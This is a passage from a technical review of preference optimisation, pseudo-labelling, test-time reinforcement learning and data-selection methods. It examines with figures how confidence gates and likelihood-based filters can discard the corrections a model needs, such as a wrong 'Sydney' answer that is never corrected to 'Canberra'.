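| p | DPO | FocalPO | Opposite emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The formula gives the most weight to pairs at p = 0.1, a margin of about −2.2, although Liu and colleagues describe the weight as highest where the margin is near zero. Pairs in the wrong order therefore still get more weight than pairs in the right order. Every pair starts at p = 0.5, so at first the gate does not distinguish the pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. The rankings that Chen and colleagues found hard to reverse were based on probability, which is a different measure from the margin.

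On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 48.2 percent with DPO and 54.7 percent with FocalPO, while that of Mistral-7B was 20.6 percent with DPO and 22.5 percent with FocalPO. The gate probably did little for Mistral. At the β of 0.01 used for that model, p stays fairly close to 0.5 unless a log ratio moves by something like a hundred nats, so FocalPO lowers the weight on nearly every pair by about the same 7 percent.

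The opposite emphasis did worse than DPO, which Liu and colleagues take as support for their approach. But it also changes DPO's weighting far more than FocalPO does. DPO gives a pair at p = 0.1 nine times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9. FocalPO lowers that factor to about 7, while the opposite emphasis raises it to about 52. The results therefore leave open whether a small shift towards the wrongly ordered pairs would also have helped, as FocalPO's small shift away from them did.

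HyPO and FocalPO can both succeed because they define a wrongly ordered pair differently. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability was 20 nats below the rejected answer's, and training has narrowed the gap to 10. FocalPO counts the pair as correctly ordered, with p = 0.73 at β = 0.1, whereas HyPO keeps training the model to reverse the order because it still favours the rejected answer.

### Dropping hard pairs

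Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, exclude difficult pairs from training entirely. They split the dataset into random halves, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's loss on the half it has not seen. They do this for three random splits and use each pair's average held-out loss as its difficulty. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains on only the easiest pairs (50 percent of the dataset for UltraFeedback), in order from easy to hard.

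The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| DPO, with labels flipped where a reward model disagrees | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 24.9 |

The gate counts a pair as hard if training on the other pairs moved the model against the pair's label, regardless of what the original model believed. A correction that many similar pairs support can therefore count as easy even if the model started out confidently wrong. A fact that nothing else in the data bears on would keep a loss near 0.693, and a preference that conflicts with the majority would have a higher loss.

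### Mislabelled, too difficult or most needed

The gains from dropping hard pairs have at least two possible explanations. The labels may be wrong or the task may be too hard for the model, in which case little is lost. Alternatively, the pairs may contain the preferences the model most needs to learn, and the test doesn't measure what the model loses without them. As with single labels, whether to drop the pairs depends on whether the model or the annotators make more mistakes on them.

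Gao and colleagues tested the first possibility by flipping the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs in a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they conclude that label noise is not the main cause. But the experiment only provides evidence against most of those labels being wrong, because flipping them all helps only in that case. If 30 percent were wrong, flipping them all would raise the error rate to 70 percent. A better test is to flip only the labels that disagreed with a reward model's ranking, which the table shows gained at most a point. But that test depends on the reward model being right about those pairs.

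Changing the learning rate did not help, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch. The best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64 percent for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 71 percent for 7 billion and 81 percent for 14 billion. Wrong labels are equally wrong for every model, so this supports the view that some pairs are merely too difficult for small models. Another possible explanation is that larger models are better at sorting the wrong labels to the very end, which would let them keep more of the good pairs.

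The pairs suggest that both explanations are partly right. Gao and colleagues print three of the hardest pairs, and at least two look mislabelled. In one, the annotator preferred a gushing paragraph about the World Cup to a plain, correct "Yes." The three examples from around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to decline, are all labelled correctly. In one of them, the preferred answer gives the right sum of two long numbers and the rejected answer gives a wrong one, so the pair is a correction in the strict sense.

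Dropping such pairs hurt performance outside the chat tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four models scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO. Three of them lost between 1 and 6 points, but Mistral-7B fell from 30.4 to 14.5 percent. When 60 percent of the pairs were kept instead of 50, it scored 28.6 percent. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the fall to answers in the wrong format and part to the loss of mathematical pairs, which are often among the difficult ones.

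Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, show that poor results from training on a pair can be due to the loss rather than the data. They call a pair difficult if the annotator's scores for its two answers are close, a measure that does not depend on the model being trained. Training with DPO on difficult pairs gave worse results than training on easy ones. When they used DPO on the easy pairs and then ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers of the difficult ones, the model improved further. One reason may be that DPO rewards only raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so when the answers are similar, both probabilities can fall. Fine-tuning ignores the comparison, so its success shows that the preferred answers were worth imitating but does not show whether the annotators were right to prefer them.

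A gate that down-weights only the pairs whose labels conflict with the model's own preferences is the most direct threat to corrections. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such a gate, which leaves all other pairs at full weight. In simulations where 20 or 30 percent of the labels were flipped, it estimated the true preferences more accurately than the competing methods. With no flipped labels, down-weighting genuine disagreements raised the error by about a tenth, from 0.162 with DPO to 0.178. Experimenters know which labels are false in a simulation, but not in real data. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, warns that pairs nobody deliberately flipped can still contain annotators' mistakes.

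## Self-training on the model's own answers

In self-training, the model labels its own training data. This takes little effort and often works well, but if the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its labels will repeat the error. The correct answer, "Canberra", then gets no weight because it is never the target. Whether such an error survives depends on how much information from outside the model enters the training.

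### A confident error becomes its own label

Developers who use pseudo-labels usually start with a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. They train the model on the labelled set, use it to predict labels for the unlabelled set, and then train it on those predictions as if they were true. Many methods apply a hard gate, keeping a pseudo-label only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold such as 0.95.

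The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, so the gate keeps the example. Each repetition raises that probability slightly, so the label passes the threshold more easily the next time.

The two-answer calculation shows that this loop strengthens weak errors much faster than confident ones. If "Sydney" starts at 0.999, training on its own label for 1,000 units of time only halves Canberra's probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, because training barely pushes an answer that is already almost certain. If "Sydney" starts at 0.6, 20 units are enough to raise it to 0.95. Without a threshold, the loop therefore does most of its damage by turning weak errors into confident ones. A threshold of 0.95 prevents that at first, but it does nothing about errors that are already confident.

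Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied this loop in image classifiers. They use "confirmation bias" to mean a model's overfitting to its own wrong pseudo-labels, which makes it more confident in them and harder to change. They illustrate it with "two moons", a toy set of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, with only four labelled points in each. Naive pseudo-labelling produced a straight boundary, although no straight line can separate the crescents. The model itself had labelled the points on the wrong side of the boundary, so training on them did little to bend it.

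They found the same problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of validation images that the classifier got wrong.

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, which keeps the network from becoming too sure of any label. Without the minimum of 16 images with true labels per batch, a batch of 100 images would contain only one on average when there are 500 labels. The minimum repeats the true labels more often, so the network gets corrections at full weight in every batch.

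A network trained on the 500 labels alone had a test error of 43.64 percent. The naive pseudo-labels may therefore have been worse than none, although that network also benefited from dropout (switching off random units during training) and extra image distortions. How well the countermeasures worked also depended on the network. With a different architecture and 500 labels, the error was still 29.50 percent with both countermeasures, because the network fitted wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true labels. Adding dropout and extra distortions reduced the error to 10.94 percent.

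### What a threshold keeps and what it discards

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines a threshold with two versions of each unlabelled image. The model first predicts the class of a slightly shifted or flipped copy. If its top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The model is usually less sure about the distorted copy, so training on the label still changes the model. When Sohn and colleagues changed both copies only slightly, accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then collapsed to 12 percent, close to guessing.

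With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the method misclassified about 5 percent of test images, compared with about 42 percent for a network trained on the labeled images alone. The next table shows how the threshold affected one such run, with the pseudo-labels measured at the end of training.

| Threshold | Unlabelled images kept (%) | Wrong labels among those kept (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
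| 0.25 | 100 | 6.39 | 6.40 |
| 0.75 | 99.82 | 5.35 | 5.09 |
| 0.95 | 98.13 | 3.47 | 4.84 |
| 0.99 | 92.14 | 2.06 | 5.05 |

A higher threshold gives cleaner labels, but at 0.95, wrong labels that pass it still make up 3.4 percent of all the images. If the model misclassifies unlabelled images about as often as test images, roughly 70 percent of the mistakes it still makes at the end are confident enough to pass the threshold.

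Accuracy also depends heavily on which images have true labels. In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues gave the model only one labelled image per class. Median accuracy was 78 percent when those ten images were the most typical of their classes, but accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than chance, when they were outliers.

In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the images that thresholds discard. Halfway through a FixMatch run with 200 labels on CIFAR-100, they measured each image's distance from the centre of its true class in the network's internal representation. They divided this by the distance to the nearest other class's centre, so a ratio near 1 means the image is close to a boundary between classes. The average ratio was 1.01 for discarded images and 0.57 for the rest. Like ratio clipping, the threshold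 mostly removes cases where the model is uncertain.

Letting more of these images in barely helps. With a related method, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on a fixed set of boundary images only from 33.3 to 34.2 percent. Jiang and colleagues instead train a small second network to correct the labels of discarded images and choose which ones to bring back, which raised accuracy on the boundary images to 46.1 percent. The gain depended on correcting the labels. With all three methods tested, bringing back the chosen images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than leaving them out, and in one case it raised the overall error from 39.55 to 44.51 percent. Across 30 combinations of method and dataset, the full technique cut the error by 1.49 points on average.

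The second network learns from how a trial update affects results on the labelled images and on images with confident pseudo-labels. The method thus treats confident pseudo-labels as true when it evaluates corrections. It also never changes a pseudo-label that has passed the threshold, so an image that the model confidently puts in the wrong class keeps that label.

### When similar examples outnumber the error

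Self-training can also remove errors without any new labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a classifier that fits the pseudo-labels while giving similar examples the same label. Suppose one photograph of a cat has the pseudo-label "dog", while many similar photographs have the pseudo-label "cat". The classifier cannot match every pseudo-label and also give all the photographs the same label. Labelling them all "cat" gives the lowest training loss, because it contradicts only the one wrong pseudo-label.

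The proof needs three conditions. In every class, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels may be wrong. Any small enough group of examples must have more than three times as many examples in its neighbourhood, counting the group itself, so that errors always border on correctly labelled examples. And similar examples must rarely belong to different classes. The error after self-training is then at most

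2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here μ is the share of examples that a small change could move into another class, and c is the smaller of two numbers: how many times larger a group's neighbourhood is than the group, and one divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. If c is 5, μ is zero and 10 percent of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the final error is at most 5 percent. As c falls towards 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

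The theorem fits FixMatch well, since FixMatch uses distorted copies to make the model consistent across similar images. It gives less assurance that self-training will correct a false belief. For a question of fact, the similar examples are other wordings of the question, such as "Which city is Australia's capital?" If the model says "Sydney" only when the wording is odd, its correct answers outnumber its wrong ones and self-training can fix the error. If it says "Sydney" to most wordings, more than a third of the labels in that class are wrong and the theorem does not apply. Training for consistency could then spread the error to the few wordings that the model used to get right.

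### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority voting removes the need for true labels. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on the same questions it has to answer, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model samples 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

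Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.5, and other wrong answers with a total probability of 0.2. The vote will nearly always pick the most common wrong answer. The table compares the average push on the logits when the reward is based on this vote with the average push when the reward is correct. The advantage is the reward minus its average.

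| Answer | Probability | Push with majority reward | Push with correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.3 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Popular wrong answer | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| All others together | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Training rewards the popular wrong answer and penalises the right one, even though the model gives the right one almost a third of the time. Sampling more answers per vote makes this worse. The right answer beats the wrong one in about 14 percent of votes with 16 samples, 3 percent with 64 and 0.01 percent with 256. Training also raises the wrong answer's share, so later votes favour it even more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes checking answers with a tool, which adds outside information.

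Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways a majority vote over a model's answers can go wrong. The first is that a small sample may miss the model's most common answer, a risk that shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The second is that the most common answer may itself be wrong, which more samples can't fix. They point out that the second case generally can't be detected without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one.

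Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why training can succeed even when many votes are wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right for only 37 percent of the problems at first, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6 percent of them on average. Most of the other answers were also wrong, so they correctly got a reward of zero even when the winning answer was wrong, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit".

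The figure of 92 percent overstates the quality of the signal, because most rewards on a problem can be correct while training makes the right answer less likely. For example, the winning answer might be wrong and have a share of 16.6 percent, while the right answer has 5 percent. About 78 percent of the rewards are then correct, and these are the zeros given to the other wrong answers. They make those answers less likely, but the right answer also loses probability, and only the wrong winning answer earns a positive advantage.

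### Measured gains and collapses

The gains in mathematics are still large. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. On MATH-500, training with majority votes did almost as well as training on the true answers to the same problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

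Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3 percent of the medium-difficulty ones, which would be odd if it had failed for lack of knowledge. After training, it solved 71.2 percent of the easiest problems, and its answers to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model seems to have learned to finish its answers properly. Its score on the hardest problems rose less, from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

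Wang and colleagues tested the same method with five small models on six benchmarks. They trained for a fixed time and reported the final result rather than the best one during training, which is fairer because a developer without labels cannot tell when to stop. Of the 30 combinations, 23 improved, four ended below the starting model and three collapsed before the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 22.0 to 33.6 percent on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics contest, but fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro.

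MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so the final score is about what guessing would achieve. The format may be part of the problem, because wrong answers fall on a few letters and can easily form a majority, whereas in a contest that asks for a number they can scatter over hundreds of values. But the format alone can't explain the result, because the 7-billion-parameter model improved on the same test, from 72.4 to 76.1 percent. That model also started with many more right answers, which makes the vote more likely to pick the right one.

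Several remedies make training more cautious when the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, so it proposes a stricter standard for rewarding an answer and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting discards all information about the losing answers, although on hard problems the right answer may be among them. Wang and colleagues train on pairs of winning and losing answers with a variant of DPO. When the vote is close, their method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the vote, which keeps the update small. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it raised the MMLU-Pro score to 45.3 percent instead of causing it to collapse.

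None of this helps when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.97, all 32 answers in a group are "Sydney" 38 percent of the time, and those groups provide no training signal. The correct answer, "Canberra", appears in only 3 percent of groups, and training penalises it there because it loses the vote.

Wang and colleagues' method adds a further obstacle by storing the answers to a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, the method discards that vote and trains the model on the stored answers. This protects earlier successes, and removing this step lowered one model's MATH-500 score from 58.4 to 56.3 percent. But if the stored answers are all "Sydney" and the model later comes to favour "Canberra", perhaps because of what it learned from other questions, the method trains it back to "Sydney".

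### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

An outside checker solves the problem of wrong labels. In mathematics it can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it can run tests. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) is an early example with language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the developer keeps the attempts that reach the known answer. When an attempt fails, the developer gives the model the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the new attempt succeeds, the developer keeps it too, but removes the hint. The model then trains on the kept attempts, and the cycle repeats.

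Later rejection sampling usually leaves out the hint and draws more samples instead. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses the checker to penalise wrong answers. The labels are only as reliable as the check, which usually covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also passes.

The model still has to sample the right answer before the checker can approve it. Sixteen samples miss "Canberra" 98 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time they miss even an answer with a probability of 0.01. Like a teacher's demonstration, STaR's hint gives the model the answer, so the model doesn't have to find it by sampling. More generally, when the behaviour that needs correcting also determines what the model samples, the model rarely produces better-rewarded alternatives, so even a perfect checker may leave the behaviour unchanged.

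Penalising wrong answers cannot fully make up for the lack of right ones, because it mostly raises the probability of other answers the model already favours, as Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, GRPO does not penalise any of them.

### Does the training add abilities or only sharpen them?

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning with a checker only sharpens a model, meaning it concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find. They often test this by having the model try each problem many times before and after training. If training adds abilities, the share of problems solved at least once should grow. If training only sharpens the model, that share should stay the same or shrink while average accuracy rises.

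Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised average accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but in ten of them it lowered the share of problems solved at least once. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share solved within 256 attempts, averaged over the four benchmarks, fell below the untrained model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The problems that got worse were mostly those whose correct solutions had been improbable from the start.

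A small weight alone would leave the probabilities of rare solutions roughly unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. They tracked correct solutions written by the untrained model and found that these became less and less probable as training went on. Between checkpoints, larger drops in these probabilities coincided with larger drops in the share of problems solved. Clipping did not prevent this, because it limits changes only for answers in the current batch.

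Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Code was more accurate at first on the Minerva benchmark, but ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems. During training the model gradually stopped using code, even though the checker made no mistakes.

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong. It also adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the untrained model's answers, so the model does not forget them. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, followed by the percentage of problems solved at least once. The models had 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem and 256 at each Minerva problem.

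| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 16.9 / 81.8 | 28.0 / 84.8 | 25.8 / 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.0 / 67.6 | 14.1 / 58.6 | 14.6 / 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2025 | 0.3 / 48.2 | 0.4 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 51.8 |

The AIME results are weaker evidence than they look, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve about 64 percent of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, so Llama's fall from 48 to 25 percent may only mean that its guesses became less varied. The fall on Minerva is stronger evidence, since its answers are not limited to a short list that guesses could cover.

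SELF's results are evidence against the claim that this kind of training can only sharpen. Models trained with SELF solved more problems at least once than the untrained model in nine of the 12 combinations, and their average accuracy was usually close to that of models trained with GRPO. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from which problems dominate the training and how much the model forgets. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Liu and co-authors, who attribute the shrinking coverage partly to reinforcement learning runs that are too short.

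Training on majority-vote answers provides another test, because it supplies no right answers from outside. If this training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, the trained model's average accuracy could never exceed the original model's majority-vote score. Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat that limit by more than 20 points on the AMC problems. What the model learned on some questions must have helped it on others, though that could include better formatting as well as better mathematics. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues found that a related model, tested on the same benchmark after training, mostly solved problems its majority vote had already solved and only occasionally solved others. They also mention findings by Shao and co-authors that even spurious rewards can improve a model, and a warning by Wu and co-authors that models may have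 memorised benchmark problems. Both are reasons to be careful about gains on well-known tests.

The strongest evidence for new successes comes from PrefixRL, a method by Setlur and colleagues that gives the model part of a correct solution to start from. The model learned to solve problems it could almost never solve before, but only after a long search had found the first correct solution.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because sharpening individual steps can produce a solution that is new as a whole. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It finds the whole solution in about one in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model finds the solution in about 12 percent of attempts, even though it could already do every step some of the time. A single fact such as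 "Canberra" can't be split into steps to practise separately.

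## Choosing examples by likelihood, and overruling a supervisor's labels

Self-training data contains few corrections because the model rarely produces them. Other datasets contain corrections written by people or stronger models, but developers often use a model's probabilities to choose which examples to train on, which can filter those corrections out. This selection works well when the dropped examples are mostly mistakes or when the remaining examples cover the same material. It does the most harm when it drops rare cases or the only example of a fact.

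### Small losses as a sign of clean labels

Image classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data tend to learn the correct labels first. Correct labels follow patterns that many images share, so the parameter updates they produce add up, while each random mistake has to be learned separately. A large network eventually memorises the mistakes too, and its test accuracy rises and then falls. Early in training, a small loss (a high probability for the given label) is therefore a sign that the label is right.

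In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) use this to select examples, training only on those with the smallest losses in each batch. The share they drop rises from zero to the proportion of wrong labels over the first ten passes through the data. They assume this proportion is known or that a developer can estimate it.

A network that selects its own examples can reinforce its own mistakes, as in self-training. Han and colleagues therefore train two networks from different random starting points, and each selects the other's training examples. The two networks make partly different mistakes, so neither simply reinforces its own.

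The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after Han and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the labels. The single network was trained with MentorNet, an earlier method.

| Wrong labels | No selection | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, always swapped for one particular class | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
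| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.25 | 80.76 | 82.32 |

With only 20 percent of labels wrong, a method that keeps every example and estimates how often each class is mistaken for another did even better, with 84.55 percent accuracy. Accuracy also depends heavily on how many examples are dropped. On handwritten digits with 45 percent wrong labels, co-teaching reached 87.63 percent accuracy when it dropped 45 percent of the examples, 97.89 percent when it dropped 56 percent, and 69.47 percent when it dropped 68 percent.

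### Rare examples leave with the noise

Those datasets have roughly equal numbers of images in every class, so the rule had no rare class to discard. Real data is usually less even. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) points out that networks learn common classes before rare ones and at first tend to mistake the rare for the common. A correct label for a rare class then has a large loss, as a wrong label does, because the network predicts a different class. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) found that, in an uneven version of CIFAR-10, mislabelled images in a common class tended to have smaller losses than correctly labelled images in a rare one.

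*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested co-teaching on images of skin lesions, 20 percent of which had wrong labels. Early in training, the method discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and the classifier's accuracy on both was zero. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes how a rule that selects examples with small losses never selects such examples, because their losses are large and stay large without training.

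This barely shows up in average measures. Suppose 20 percent of all labels are wrong, and correct examples of a rare class make up 1 percent of the data. If the rule drops the 20 percent of examples with the largest losses, and these are the whole rare class plus mislabeled examples, then 98.75 percent of the remaining labels are correct. The dataset would look almost clean to a developer, even though it had lost an entire class.

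Comparing losses only among examples with the same label avoids much of this. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves that within such a group, correct examples have smaller losses than wrong ones if the network is close enough to the ideal one. It recommends selecting examples within each class by their average loss over training. That works for ten classes with many images each, but a language model's training data may contain only one example whose answer is "Canberra", leaving no others to compare it with.

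### The response the model already finds likely

Developers fine-tuning a model often have several good responses to the same instruction. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) proposes choosing the response that the model gives the highest probability before fine-tuning. Its method, GRAPE, collects responses from various models and datasets, scores each with that model, keeps every instruction with its most probable response, and then fine-tunes with the standard loss.

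In a controlled experiment, they used about 80,000 instructions in coding, mathematics and logic. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

| Model | Original responses | Only responses from the strongest model | Three times as many responses | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

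They then chose among existing responses to 350,000 instructions from two open collections. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 when trained on responses chosen with GRAPE, 34.2 when trained on every response, and 32.8 when trained on a random response to each instruction. It averaged 30.8 when trained on what appear to be the least probable responses, although the table labels that row "Highest".

Whether GRAPE filters out corrections depends on how the candidate responses differ. In the controlled experiment, the researchers had checked the answers in the collected responses, so GRAPE mostly chose between different routes to a right answer. Choosing the most familiar route can help a correction, because the model has less unfamiliar wording to learn along with the new fact. In the second experiment, the researchers applied no further filter. If two responses are identical except that one contains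 "Canberra" and the other "Sydney", GRAPE always picks "Sydney". When the wording also differs, the wording usually decides the choice, because the gap of 6.9 nats between the two names is only about 0.1 nats per token in a sixty-token response.

Favoring likely responses fails when taken to the extreme. The most probable responses would come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this by training on solutions written by a fine-tuned copy of the same model, and Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 36.8 to 29.4. The researchers attribute such declines to a loss of variety in the solutions.

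### Familiar or informative

GRAPE's experiments used a single pass through the training data, which favours familiar responses. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained for longer in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*. They had two larger models write solutions to each of about 12,000 mathematics problems, then trained student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on either the most probable or the least probable solution to each problem.

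After one pass through the training data, every student did better on nearly all of the ten benchmarks when trained on the probable solutions. After five passes, the 8-billion-parameter student did better with the improbable solutions on nine benchmarks, and the 7-billion-parameter student did better with them on six and tied on one. The three smaller students still mostly did better with the probable solutions. When trained on improbable solutions, the smallest student tended to repeat the question or get stuck on one wrong answer.

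Many of the differences are small. Each score is the best of up to 20 checkpoints, and on AIME the 8-billion-parameter student's lead after five passes, 43.33 against 40.00 percent, amounts to one problem. The students also come from different model families, but the comparison between the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 shows the same pattern. The overall pattern also fits the calculation for the standard loss, in which an improbable target takes longer to learn but learning does not stall. A developer who compares selection rules after one pass could therefore mistake slower learning for poor data.

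Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, looked for a measure that rewards both familiarity and novelty. They fine-tuned five students on solutions from each of eleven teachers. Neither the strongest teachers nor those whose text had the highest probability under the student reliably produced the best students. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on solutions with an average surprisal of 0.55 per token led to a score of 47.6, compared with 52.0 at a surprisal of 0.65 and 42.7 at 1.36.

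Their measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, divides the sum of the tokens' ranks in the student's predictions by the sum of their surprisals. A low ratio is better, and means the text contains many tokens that are improbable in absolute terms but still rank near the top of the student's predictions. Across the five students, the measure's rank correlation with performance after training averaged 0.86.

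This measure handles the Canberra example unusually well. "Canberra" has rank 3 and a surprisal of 6.9, a ratio of 0.43, while "Sydney" has rank 1 and a surprisal of 0.03, a ratio of about 33. If sixty tokens have an average surprisal of 0.65 and an overall ratio of 2.89, the values for the best teacher of Qwen2.5-7B, adding "Canberra" improves the ratio to 2.52, while adding "Sydney" worsens it slightly to 2.91. But a plausible mistake would improve the ratio just as much, so the measure is safe only for solutions that someone has checked.

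### Perplexity filters on pretraining text

Developers also filter the much larger body of pretraining text, commonly by dropping documents whose perplexity is too high. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) defines perplexity as the exponential of the average surprisal per token.

Developers normally score the data with a separate, already trained model. At the start of pretraining, the new model spreads its probability almost evenly over all tokens, so its perplexity would not indicate quality. The model-based quality filters that *AboutMe* (2024) examines likewise score a page by its similarity to a reference collection that someone has chosen as high quality. These filters are therefore not gates in the sense used here, but they determine what the new model will later assign low probability to.

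Perplexity filters are unlikely to remove a document because of a single surprising fact. If a document of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 20, raising one token's surprisal from 0.03 to 6.9 nats raises the perplexity only to about 20.1. A dialect affects far more tokens. If unfamiliar grammar and spelling add half a nat to the average surprisal, the perplexity rises to 33, and a filter could drop the document however accurate it is.

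*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that the reference collections may be biased against particular dialects and demographic groups, and the survey from 2025 cites a finding that classifier-based filters may remove good text in dialect and colloquial language. The best-documented case is a filter that doesn't use probabilities. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining data, cites earlier work showing that the list of banned words used for C4, a large web collection, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. The evidence that quality filters in general remove dialects is therefore better than the evidence that perplexity filters do. The damage could compound, because a model pretrained on filtered text will assign the dialect low probability, and a gate in fine-tuning would then reduce the weight of examples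 written in it.

### Facts the model does not know

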